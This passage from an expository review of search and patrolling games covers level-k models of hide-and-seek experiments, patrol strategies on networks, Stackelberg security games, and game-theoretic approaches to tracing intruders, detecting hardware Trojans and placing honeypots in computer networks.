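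In the version that Crawford and Iriberri prefer, the ends attract level-0 players even more than the B does. A level-1 hider therefore chooses the inner A, and a level-1 seeker looks at one of the ends. A level-2 seeker expects the hider to be in the inner A and looks there. The table below continues this reasoning, with players choosing at random between equally good boxes. Crawford and Iriberri estimated the shares from the combined data of all six experiments and assumed they are the same for hiders and seekers.

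| Level | Share of players | Hider chooses | Seeker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Inner A | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or inner A | Inner A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or inner A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | B or either end |

In the model, level-1 hiders always choose the inner A and level-2 hiders choose it half the time, so the predicted share of hiders choosing it is 19 + 16 = 35%. Level-2 seekers always choose it and level-3 seekers choose it half the time, so the predicted share of seekers is 32 + 12 = 44%. The observed figures were 37% and 46%. The model thus reproduces the seekers' stronger preference for the inner A without assuming that they think differently from hiders.

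Other models can fit the data too. One assumes that players randomise optimally, but that seekers enjoy choosing a box that stands out and hiders dislike it. This model fits slightly better, but only if the hiders' dislike is almost twice as strong as the seekers' enjoyment, and nobody has explained why it should be. Crawford and Iriberri also fitted each model to one experiment at a time and used it to predict the other five. Their model predicted better than three of the four alternatives. The fourth, a level-k model in which level-0 hiders and seekers can behave differently, had a 10% lower error.

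### Objections to the level-k explanation

A level-k model depends on what it assumes level-0 players do, and researchers can choose this assumption to suit their data. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, devised a test that avoids this problem. 200 people played hide-and-seek with rows of four or eight boxes in which one was the odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Another 80 played a matching game, which both players win if they choose the same box, and a mismatching game, which both win if they choose different ones.

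In the matching game, people chose the odd box 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight. If the level-k model is right, level-0 players must favour that box. The model then predicts who should choose it in the other games: only seekers at level 1, only people trying to mismatch at level 2, only hiders at level 3, and all three at level 4. The odd box should therefore get at least a third of the choices, averaged over the three roles. Allowing for mistakes lowers this minimum to 31% with four boxes and 28% with eight, but the actual figures were 22% and 16%.

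Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that this test of the model is too strict. Even a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, so level-0 behaviour need not be the same in both. People who want to match may also reason differently, by asking which choice would be best if they both made it. Crawford proposes a theory that combines this reasoning with level-k thinking. The defence is plausible, but a researcher needs to know which kind of reasoning a game will trigger before the theory can predict anything.

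Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also questioned the pattern itself. In the games most like the original ones, hiders chose the inner ordinary box 26% of the time, barely more than chance, while seekers chose it 33% of the time. If players divided their other choices evenly between the two ends, seekers would have found the hider about 24% of the time, which means they no longer had an advantage. Crawford points out that the inner box was still the seekers' favourite and that they chose it more often than hiders did, but this is only half of the original pattern.

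The two sides also disagree about how impressive the model's fit is. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues counted 18 possible patterns of favourite boxes and found that plausible level-k models could produce seven of them. Crawford objects that this treats all 18 patterns as equally likely, even though no rival theory explains the observed pattern without assuming an unexplained difference between hiders and seekers.

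The dispute depends partly on which boxes stand out. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured this in four experiments, and Crawford and Iriberri's model did not explain people's behaviour with any of the measurements. Wolff also proposed a simpler explanation, a rule based on participants' "lucky numbers", the options they said they would pick in a lottery. This rule fitted the data better than any earlier model and also accounts for the seekers' advantage. Wolff (2021) found that people's choices bunch together much as they do in lottery betting, and that this is common even among hiders. The level-k model is one possible explanation of the four-box results, but there is substantial evidence against it.

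### Hiding things in a room

Experiments with boxes in a row leave out the walking and looking that real searches involve. In *Not All Locations Are Created Equal*, Legge, Spetch and colleagues (2012) asked students to hide three objects under the floor tiles of a room and to look for three that someone else had hidden. In the first experiment, 102 students used a real room with 71 tiles and 141 used a virtual copy with 73. Two later experiments with virtual rooms had almost 400 participants each.

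The students did not choose tiles at random. They hid objects further from the door than they searched for them, and their hiding places were more spread out than the places they searched. Across the experiments, they preferred the middle of the room for hiding and the corners for searching. Hiders avoided tiles near a window, and searchers were drawn to a dark area. Both players favoured the same box in the four-box games, which helped seekers, but their preferences differed in the room, which probably helped hiders.

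Hiding far from the door makes sense if the searcher starts there and wants to save time, as in the network games. But people also hid far from the door when the searcher had only three tries, so the number of tries mattered more than distance. This may still have been a good choice, because searchers tended to start closer to the door.

Hiders also chose different tiles, and were better at recovering what they had hidden, if they knew they would later have to find the objects themselves. The need to recover the objects is a reason to choose a memorable place, and a search game that counts only the other player's success leaves it out.

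### What biased hiding means for optimal play

These experiments cast doubt on the optimal strategies as predictions of what people do, but not as advice. In the first four-box experiment, a hider who chose at random would have been found 25% of the time instead of 32%, without knowing anything about the seekers' habits. Seekers who chose at random, however, would have lost their advantage and won only 25% of the time.

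A player who knows an opponent's habits can do even better. A seeker who always opened the third box would have won 40% of the time, and a hider who always used the last box would have lost only 11% of the time. But either player would lose every time to an opponent who noticed the pattern, a risk that the optimal strategy avoids.

It is also hard to judge from group averages whether individuals play optimally. If each quarter of the hiders always used a different one of four boxes, the group would look random to a seeker who met each hider once, but a seeker who met the same hider repeatedly would soon learn where to look. Group averages are a safer guide when a large group departs systematically from the optimal frequencies because, as Crawford and Iriberri note, many of its members then probably share a reason for doing so.

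Experience may not correct these biases. The four-box experiments recorded people's first reactions to an unfamiliar game, but *Hide and seek in Arizona* (2003) reports that laboratory subjects who played a simple hide-and-seek game repeatedly still departed from optimal play. The departures differed between hiders and seekers and between two versions of the game. Subjects' successive choices were also positively correlated, whereas an optimal player in a repeated game of this kind can choose independently each time, so that past choices don't help predict the next one.

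## Patrolling against an attacker who chooses the time

A searcher looks for someone who is already hiding, whereas a guard has to be in the right place while an attack is under way. *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) adapts search games to the guard's problem. The attacker picks a place, such as a room in a museum, and a time to start, and he needs m consecutive periods there to succeed. The patroller can move to a neighbouring room in each period, and she wins if she is in the attacked room during any of those m periods. Neither player sees the other beforehand, and the payoff is the probability that she intercepts the attack.

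### A closed route through every room

Suppose there are n rooms and a closed route that visits each of them once, as when the rooms form a ring. If m is at most n, the value of the game is m/n.

If the attacker fixes a starting time and chooses one of the n rooms at random, the patroller catches him with probability at most m/n, because she can visit at most m different rooms during the attack.

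The patroller can guarantee a probability m/n of catching the attacker by starting at a random room on the route and following it in one direction forever. During any attack she visits m successive rooms. All n stretches of m rooms are equally likely, and m of them contain the attacked room.

With ten rooms and attacks that last three periods, the patroller intercepts 30% of attacks. Her only random choice is where to start, but she needs it because an attacker who knew her starting room could strike a room just after she left and always finish before she returned.

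The attacker's half of the argument works on any network, so adding corridors to the ring cannot raise the value above m/n. Removing one can lower it a lot. Suppose attacks last nine periods. On a ring of ten rooms, the patroller intercepts 90% of them. Removing one corridor turns the ring into a line, and the attacker can then choose one of the two end rooms at random. The patroller cannot visit both within nine periods, so the value falls to 50%, which she can guarantee by walking back and forth from a random starting point. Alpern and colleagues suggest designing buildings that need guarding with a closed route through every room.

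The attacker gains nothing by varying his starting time on the ring, but he does in other layouts. For example, with six rooms in a line, a shift of five periods and an attack that lasts three, he can start in period 1, 2 or 3. He should attack each end room with probability 3/8, starting at a random time, and each of the two middle rooms with probability 1/8, always starting in period 2. The patroller then intercepts 37.5% of attacks. If he had to make all three starting times equally likely in every room, she could intercept 43.3%.

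### Pipelines and trees

An attacker can strike a road or pipeline anywhere along its length. In *Continuous Patrolling Games*, Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki (2020) let the attacker choose any point on a network and any starting time. The attack lasts for time α, and the patroller moves at speed 1. If the network has total length μ and an Eulerian tour, the value is α/μ, by the same argument as for the ring.

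A tour of a tree has length 2μ and reaches each dead end only once. If the patroller repeats such a tour from a random starting point, she intercepts an attack at a dead end with probability α/(2μ). She passes points near a dead end twice, but the two visits are so close together that the second adds little to her chance of intercepting an attack there.

She can do better by visiting these areas more often. A point is outlying if cutting the tree there would leave a piece shorter than α/2, and E is the total length of the outlying parts. The patroller tours the whole tree and adds a second tour of each outlying part, timed so that she visits every point at least twice, with at least α between the two visits. This takes time 2(μ + E). Each visit falls within a given attack with probability α/(2(μ + E)), and the two visits cannot both fall within the same attack, so she intercepts any attack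 with probability at least α/(μ + E).

For example, suppose four arcs of lengths 6, 6, 2 and 1 meet at a centre, so μ = 15, and attacks last 6 units of time. The outlying parts are the outer 3 units of each long arc and the whole of each short one, so E = 9. The patroller intercepts 6/24 = 25% of attacks, compared with 20% for the ordinary tour.

Alpern and colleagues conjectured that this strategy is optimal on every tree, but could prove it only in certain cases. One of these, a star with arcs of lengths 6, 1 and 1, is a counterexample to an earlier conjecture that the ordinary tour is optimal whenever an attack lasts long enough for the patroller to cross the tree. With α = 7, the value is 7/15, while the ordinary tour guarantees only 7/16.

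Bui and Lidbetter (2022), in *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks*, proved the conjecture by finding a way to attack that no patrol can intercept much more often than α/(μ + E). The attacker picks his starting time at random from a very long period, so he only has to decide where to strike:

- In the inner part of the tree, he attacks a random point, with probability 1/(μ + E) for each unit of length.
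- In the outlying parts, he doubles the probability per unit of length but attacks only the dead ends. He chooses among them with the equal branch density distribution, which is also the optimal way to hide on a tree.

In the example, the attacker attacks the inner part with probability 1/4, the end of each long arc with probability 1/4, and the ends of the short arcs with probabilities 1/6 and 1/12.

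The proof shows that the patroller cannot intercept attacks faster in one part of the tree than in another. In the inner part, she can check at most one unit of length per unit of time. In an outlying part, she has to walk in and back out, so each unit of length takes twice as long, which cancels the doubled probability of attack there. Waiting at a dead end doesn't help her, because each outlying branch is at most α/2 long and so receives at most α/(μ + E) of the attacks. She can save a walk by beginning or ending her patrol at a dead end, but this saving matters less as the attacker's period gets longer.

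For networks with loops, the game is easier to solve when attacks are short, and many cases with long attacks remain unsolved. On the network of three equal arcs, which was hard to solve as a search game, the value is α/3 for attacks that last up to 2 units. The patroller follows a route of length 6 that covers each arc twice without turning straight back, so at least 2 units of time pass between visits to the same point.

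### A patroller in uniform

A fixed route works only if the attacker cannot see the patroller. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern and Katsikas, 2018) describes how policemen in the 1970s walked back and forth through the ten cars of New York subway trains. A mugger in an end car could wait for the policeman to leave and then have 17 periods before he returned. In the ring of ten rooms, an attacker who sees the patroller leave can always finish before she returns, so her 30% chance of catching him falls to zero.

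In a later paper with the same title, Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2020) solved a game in which the patroller can reach any of n places from a central base in one period. She does not remember where she has been. Whenever she is at the base, she goes to each place with probability p and otherwise stays for another period. The attacker waits at his chosen place and sees her only when she is there. After she leaves, he decides how long to wait before striking.

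The attacker should always strike in the second period of the patroller's absence. In the first period she is certain to be at the base and could come straight back, but by the second she may have gone somewhere else.

If attacks last two periods, she can intercept this one only if she is still at the base when it starts and then goes to the right place. Given that she has not already returned to the attacker, she is still at the base with probability (1 − np)/(1 − p). The probability of interception is therefore

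p(1 − np)/(1 − p).

A patroller who never lingered at the base would have p = 1/n and intercept nothing. The best choice is p = 1 − √(1 − 1/n), which gives a value of (√n − √(n − 1))². With ten places, she should stay at the base about 49% of the time, and she intercepts 2.6% of attacks, compared with 10% for a hidden patroller. As n grows, the value approaches 1/(4n), a quarter of the hidden patroller's 1/n.

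The uniform matters less if attacks take longer. With ten places, the probabilities of interception for a patroller without memory are:

| Length of attack | Hidden | In uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 10% | 2.6% |
| 3 periods | 14.5% | 10% |
| 5 periods | 23.1% | 19% |

When an attack lasts three periods, a patroller who is elsewhere when it starts still has time to return to the base and visit one more place, so she has no reason to linger at the base.

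Kyle Lin found in 2019 that wearing a uniform does not put patrollers at a disadvantage in a different model, where several of them go round a perimeter on fixed paths. Alpern and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a patroller who has passed the attacker never comes back, so the attacker has to worry only about the next one. They also think that the usual reason for uniforms is deterrence, which is absent from their model because the attacker always attacks.

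### Knowing the plan but not the position

*Patrol Security Game* (2024) considers three kinds of attacker, all of whom know the patroller's strategy in advance. Some learn whenever she reaches any site, some see her leave their own site, and some never learn her position.

*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) also allows for an attacker who knows the patroller's strategy but not her position. The attack, such as a hidden listening device, does harm until she finds it, so she wants to keep the expected time to discovery as short as possible wherever the attack is. If travel takes no time, she should divide her effort in proportion to the average time she would need to find an attack in each place with her full effort. If those times are one hour in one place and three in another, she should give them 1/4 and 3/4 of her effort, and discovery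 then takes four hours on average in either. This is the sum of the two times, just as the value of the box game with a moving hider is a sum over the boxes.

When travel between places takes time, the best patrol depends on their layout. Mellor and colleagues prove that if the places are in a line, the best back-and-forth patrol beats any cycle that searches each place only once.

### When the defender commits first

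In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on this model. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights.

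Patrolling games are usually zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game the value doesn't depend on who commits first. Suppose the value to the defender is v. If she announces her optimal mixed strategy, she gets at least v, because that strategy guarantees v against every reply. She cannot get more, because the attacker has a mixed strategy that holds her to v whatever she does. The same reasoning applies if the attacker commits first. In the ring of ten rooms, the patroller can announce that she will start in a random room and walk clockwise, and still intercept 30% of attacks.

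This works only if she keeps the result of the random choice secret. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from choosing an action at random and then revealing it. A patroller who announces her starting room intercepts nothing. The uniform puts her at a disadvantage in a similar way, because it reveals her actual movements.

When interests are not exactly opposed, commitment can help because it changes what the other player wants to do. Conitzer gives this example, in which the leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

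| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays up, which is better for her whatever the follower does, so he plays left and she gets 1. If she can commit to playing down, he plays right and she gets 2. If she commits to playing down 51% of the time, he still prefers right, and she gets 2.49 on average. She can get as close as she likes to 2.5. In a zero-sum game she could not gain this way, because any reply better for her would be worse for him.

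Real security problems are rarely zero-sum. An attacker may care about publicity, for instance, or about the cost of the attack. The defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching her. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this uncertainty often doesn't matter. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of the group, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The airport game meets this condition, but the air marshal game does not, because marshals have to fly complete round trips.

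Korzhyk and colleagues show how much this can matter with a single guard who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants to strike targets 3 or 4, so if both sides move at once, the defender always guards targets 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If she commits to guarding targets 1 and 2 just under half the time, he prefers target 1, and she gets about 9.5. She therefore does better by sometimes guarding targets he will never attack, but only if he knows she is doing so.

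Such cases seem to be rare. In computer experiments without the condition on groups, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best commitment was almost always an equilibrium strategy as well. However, it was not one in many games where the attacker could strike several targets at once.

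## Search games applied to computer security

In computer security, the intruder is often already inside the network, and the defender has to find out where. This is closer to the original search game than the work of patrols and air marshals, who protect targets before an attacker reaches them. A few computer scientists have applied that game directly.

### Tracing an attack

Attackers often route their traffic through a series of other machines, so an administrator who wants to trace an attack to its source has to identify the machines in between. In 2014, Chapman, Tyson and colleagues, in *Playing Hide-and-Seek*, modelled this task as a game on a network:

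| In the game | In attack tracing |
|---|---|
| Searcher | The administrator |
| Hider | The attacker |
| k hidden objects | The intermediate machines the attacker used |
| Network | The machines and connections the attack could have passed through |
| Cost of crossing an arc | The work of getting from one machine to the next |

The search ends when the administrator finds all k objects, and the payoff is the total cost of the arcs she has crossed. In the model, she searches one place at a time because much of this work is manual. For example, an investigator may have to contact hundreds of network operators separately.

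Chapman and colleagues simulated the game rather than solving it. They used random networks of 100 nodes, and each game lasted 120 rounds. One searcher wandered at random from node to node. Another kept count of where the hider had hidden objects before, visited the most-used nodes first, and then wandered at random until she had found all the objects.

In the first experiment, the attacker hid one object and was b times as likely to choose his favourite node as each of the others. Learning his habits made a notable difference only when b was about 45 or more. With 99 other nodes to choose from, a 45-fold preference puts the object in the favourite node only 45/144 of the time, or 31%. However, the paper gives the greatest possible bias as 100, which makes sense only if b compares the favourite node with an even split. The figure would then be 45%. For comparison, the textbook *Invitation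 to Cybersecurity* cites a four-box experiment in which 45% of hiders chose the same box, although people with 100 places to choose from may spread out more.

A searcher who checks the favourite node first avoids most of the search whenever the object is there, so the share of the search cost she saves is roughly the probability that it is there. The saving is about 9% for a tenfold bias and 31% for a 45-fold one, and it grows gradually, with no threshold at 45. Chapman and colleagues plotted costs on a logarithmic scale, which makes small savings hard to see.

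In another experiment, the attacker hid 50 objects and always favoured the same 50 nodes. The searcher who learned did notably better than the one who wandered only when she used her knowledge of nearly all 50. The random walk is partly to blame, because it keeps returning to nodes the searcher has already visited. But a similar pattern appears without it. Suppose the searcher can check any machine directly and never checks one twice. She starts with the hiding places she knows and then goes through the other machines in random order:

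| Hiding places known | Average checks to find all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 25 | 98 |
| 40 | 95 |
| 45 | 92 |
| 49 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 |

With five hiding places still unknown, she has to check most of the remaining 55 machines, because the last object is usually near the end of a random order.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that an administrator who knows only some of the attacker's machines should wait for more information before trying to reconstruct the attacker's path. This is good advice only if an incomplete path is useless. If each machine is worth finding on its own, knowing where 45 of them are reduces the number of checks needed to find 45 machines from about 89 to 45.

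Learning gave no advantage when the number of objects that followed the attacker's habits varied randomly from round to round. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the parameters they chose, especially the number of objects relative to the size of the network, and suggest setting them from real security data.

### What the random-direction tour protects against

Chapman and colleagues also tested Alpern and Gal's random-direction tour, in which the searcher follows a closed route through the whole network and tosses a coin to choose the direction. They report that it was little better than always going the same way, and the difference was not statistically significant.

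The theory predicts this result. The simulated hider chose its place uniformly at random, so both searchers cover half the route on average before finding it. The coin toss protects the searcher against a hider who anticipates the route and waits at the end of it. The simulation did not include such a hider, so it could not show this benefit.

Chapman and colleagues say that a searcher who follows the tour until she has found everything searches at most half of it on average, but this holds only for a single object. If the attacker hides one object in the first machine on a loop of 100 and another in the last, the searcher needs all 100 checks in either direction.

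They also object that many real networks have no route that uses every connection exactly once. This is true, but the random Chinese postman tour works on any connected network, provided the searcher has a map to plan it. Lidbetter proved that this tour takes at most a third longer than the best possible search for a single immobile hider.

Another of their criticisms is that game theory assumes unrealistically rational opponents, but the tour's guarantee holds against careless hiders too.

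### Malicious circuits hidden in chips

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, made during design or manufacture, that can leak secrets or make the chip fail. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for one as hide-and-seek on a network whose nodes are the chip's logic gates and whose arcs are the connections between them. The Trojan is a small extra circuit wired in among the gates. The searcher can examine any node without having to travel to it, and each look takes one unit of effort. Unlike in most search games, the searcher doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

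A failed look therefore makes each remaining place more likely to hold a Trojan, as usual, but it also makes it more likely that the chip is clean. Suppose a chip has a 1/2 chance of containing a Trojan and the searcher always recognises one when she looks in the right place. If she has searched half the places without finding one, the chance that the chip contains a Trojan is 1/3, and after nine tenths it is 1/11. It reaches zero only when she has looked everywhere, so at some point she has to decide whether another look is worth the effort.

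Solving this as a game would require a penalty for stopping too early. Sarihi and colleagues do not set one or work out optimal strategies. They say that the searcher stops after one look if there is no Trojan, but she could do that only if she already knew there was none. They cite Kamhoua and colleagues, who found that inserting no Trojan can be an effective strategy for an attacker, because the defender still has to wonder whether there is one.

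The paper's main contribution is Seeker1, a set of test circuits. Most older test sets contain mainly infected circuits, and researchers know where the Trojans are, so they can tune their detectors to them. Seeker1 was built by rewriting each of eight standard circuits in 18 ways that change its structure but not what it computes. Some versions contain a Trojan, and a judge keeps the answers secret for three years.

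Sarihi and colleagues tried three detectors. RL_HT_DETECT and DETERRENT feed test inputs to a circuit and compare its behaviour with that of a trusted copy. They never raise false alarms. HW2VEC doesn't need a trusted copy, because it uses a neural network to examine the circuit's structure.

HW2VEC found nearly all the Trojans before the circuits were rewritten. Afterwards, it found between 0% and 80%, depending on the circuit and how it was rewritten. For this test, it was trained on 26 infected circuits and 11 clean ones. Adding 16 more clean circuits reduced false alarms but also lowered the detection rate to between 0% and 20%.

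To compare detectors, the paper uses the score

(1 − F) / (1/α + M),

where F is the share of clean circuits that raise a false alarm, M is the share of Trojans the detector misses, and α is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With α = 10, a perfect detector scores 10, and one that calls every circuit clean scores 0.91. RL_HT_DETECT averaged 5.55 and DETERRENT 1.31. A detector with no false alarms gets these scores if it misses 8% and 66% of Trojans.

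HW2VEC averaged 3.33 with the first training set and 1.66 with the second. The first average probably includes the original circuits, where HW2VEC did much better. It cannot come from the rewritten circuits alone, because a detector that finds 80% of Trojans scores at most 3.33, even without false alarms, and HW2VEC found far fewer than that in half of those circuits.

Seeker1 is a more realistic test than its predecessors because detectors have to recognise clean circuits as well as infected ones. However, its Trojans are fixed in advance, so it cannot test detectors against an attacker who adapts to them.

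### Newer models of intrusion

An intruder who has broken into one machine often uses it to reach others, which security specialists call lateral movement. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) model this as a true search game in which the intruder is the searcher and the hider designs the network.

In a network of n machines without loops, the intruder's branch-by-branch search takes about n/2 steps on average to find a hiding place near the entrance. Bloch and colleagues show that a single loop can raise this to about 2n/3. Suppose the entrance has three connections, one leading to the hiding place and two to the ends of a long loop. The intruder then has a 2/3 chance of going all the way round the loop first. A modified method limits the average to about 9n/16. With 1,000 machines, the three figures are about 500, 667 and 563. No one yet knows whether a better method could bring the average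 back to about n/2.

Bahamondes and Dahan suggest applying their hide-and-seek game to a utility company that inspects its network with imperfect sensors, where an attacker can strike several components at once. Their solution applies directly if each component is within range of only one possible sensor position. If the ranges overlap, the problem is much harder.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models a moving intruder in a game that falls somewhere between a search game and a patrolling game. The intruder starts at an unknown place and moves towards a valuable target. The defender returns at random times and chooses a few places to protect. The payoff is the probability that the intruder reaches the target before the defender's next visit.

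In Kouam and Rass's small example, the intruder can take either of two short routes, where he has an 80% chance of success if the route is unprotected, or a long one, where he has a 35% chance. The defender can protect one place. If the intruder sees her choice, he takes an unprotected short route and keeps his 80% chance. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed choices because organisations find it hard to act on random ones. But if the defender tossed a coin to decide which short route to protect, the intruder's chance would fall to 40%, even if he knew about the coin toss, as long as he didn't see the result.

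The timing of the visits also matters. The 80% and 35% figures fit an intruder who takes an average of three steps between visits at regular intervals. The short routes take two steps and the long one takes four. If the visits come at random times with the same average gap, his chance of completing two steps falls to 56%, and of completing four to 32%. But random visits are worse for the defender when the target is eight steps away. The intruder then reaches it 10% of the time instead of 1%, because some gaps are very long.

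Other recent papers study similar problems with different kinds of games. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models a defender who chooses sensors and an attacker who chooses a route, which makes it a security game. *CyGym* (2025) uses the term "search cost" for the attacker but simulates a broader contest over software vulnerabilities. In its simulations, the defender scans less often as the network grows, because each scan still has a cost but covers a smaller share of the machines.

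Work on honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract intruders, also tends to use games other than search games. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) studies what share of machines should be decoys when attackers try to judge from outward signs which machines are real. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) models decoy placement as a game in which the defender commits to a strategy first and is uncertain about the attackers.

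Decoys would also fit easily into a search game. Suppose a network has one valuable machine, m decoys and some ordinary machines. The intruder cannot tell them apart, and he loses if he enters a decoy. If the defender places them all at random, the intruder reaches the valuable machine before any decoy with probability 1/(m + 1), whatever order he chooses. He can guarantee the same chance by searching in random order, so this is the value of the game. One decoy reduces his chance to 50% and four reduce it to 20%, however many ordinary machines there are.

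### Maps and movement

Chapman and colleagues' networks had 100 nodes, but real ones can be far larger. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a widely used set of records from a working network with 17,684 machines and 12,425 users. The simplest results in search theory still apply at that size. If all the machines take equally long to check, a defender who checks them in random order finds a single intruder after 8,842.5 checks on average, and no other method guarantees a lower average.

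The defender needs a complete list of machines for this, but not a map of their connections. If the intruder is on a machine missing from the list, she never finds him and the guarantee fails.

The defender needs a map of the network only if moving between machines takes time or effort. If she can query any machine from a central console, she can check them in any order without travelling, so postman tours are irrelevant and the box games that Lidbetter reviews are the right model. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that some security problems are like this. The network games fit an intruder better, since he can reach new machines only through those he already controls. He can return to those machines with little effort, so expanding search is the natural model. Attack tracing also involves a kind of travel if the defender uses the records on one machine to find the next one to examine.

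A defender may also be able to check many machines at once. As in Gal and Casas's game, extra checks eventually stop helping, and the defender then has to improve detection on the machine where detection is weakest.

### Intruders that copy themselves

Most search games have a single hider, but malicious software can copy itself. Copies make an intruder easier to discover and harder to remove. If there are k copies among n machines and the defender checks the machines in random order, she finds the first copy after (n + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average and the last after k times as many checks. With 100 machines, she needs 50.5 checks on average to find a single intruder. If there are three copies, she finds the first after about 25 checks and the last after about 76.

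The solved games with several hidden objects still apply if the number of copies is fixed and the defender knows it. They no longer apply if the intruder makes new copies during the search, because a machine the defender has found clean may be infected later. Her speed then matters more than the order in which she searches. Suppose she checks machines at random, each one every ten days on average, and removes any copy she finds. If each copy makes a new one every 20 days, it produces half a copy on average before she removes it, and the infection dies out. If it makes one every five days, it produces two on average, and the infection spreads.

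*GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) uses an epidemic model in which attackers and defenders choose how much effort to make. In one simulation, where the attacker's efforts had more effect than the defender's, the infection settled at about 100 machines instead of dying out or overwhelming the network.

### Misses and false alarms

Search theory has good solutions for searches that can miss the hider, but they usually assume that each look is independent of the others. Under that assumption, a scan that finds an intruder half the time will find it 75% of the time if the defender runs it twice. The assumption is often wrong for software, because a scanner that fails to recognise a particular program will probably fail again on the next scan. Repeated scans then add little, and the defender needs a different kind of test.

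False alarms are a bigger problem, because in most search games the search ends as soon as the searcher detects something. According to *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026), systems that look for unusual behaviour tend to raise many false alarms, because legitimate users sometimes do unusual things. The records described in *SENTINEL-RL* contain about 1.65 billion events over 58 days, or about 28 million a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one event in a million would raise about 28 false alarms a day.

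If someone can investigate each alarm and determine for certain whether it is real, false alarms only add to the search time. Suppose a scan takes one minute, 5% of clean machines raise an alarm, and each investigation takes an hour. A clean machine then takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 minutes instead of one. If all the machines are alike, the defender should still search them in random order.

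The search has no clear end if nobody can be certain whether an alarm is real. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is on a particular machine, and a test gives a positive result for 90% of infected machines and 5% of clean ones. One positive result raises the probability to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%, if the tests' errors are independent. The defender has to decide how sure she needs to be before she acts.

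*Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (Zhang, Liang and Liu, 2026) builds this decision into a game in which robots look for a moving target on a grid. The search ends when the robots' estimated probability that the target is present is close to 1 for one cell and close to 0 for every other. Zhang and colleagues prove that this eventually happens if the robots' chance of covering the target's cell never falls below some fixed level and their sensors are accurate enough. But the rule for ending the search depends only on these estimates, so the search could end with the wrong cell identified, and the proof does not limit how often that happens.

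### What the intruder wants

An intruder's aims are rarely the exact opposite of the defender's. He may want to steal data or demand a ransom, and hiding is only a means to that end. The defender cares about how soon she finds him, but also about the cost of scanning and the disruption it causes.

The searcher's guarantee still holds after this change. If her strategy finds a hider within 50.5 checks on average wherever he is, it does so regardless of what he wants. But that strategy may no longer be her best one. If she knows the intruder is after customer records, she should check the machines that hold them first. Search theory is also less useful for predicting where he will hide, because he may accept a higher risk of discovery for better access.

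Average search time can also be the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose the network has 100 machines and the intruder can copy what he wants in the time the defender takes to make 20 checks. If she checks the machines in random order, she has a 20% chance of finding him in time, wherever he is. If she instead follows a fixed list, tossing a coin to decide which end to start from, she still needs 50.5 checks on average, the same as with random order, but an intruder in the middle of the list always finishes before she reaches him.
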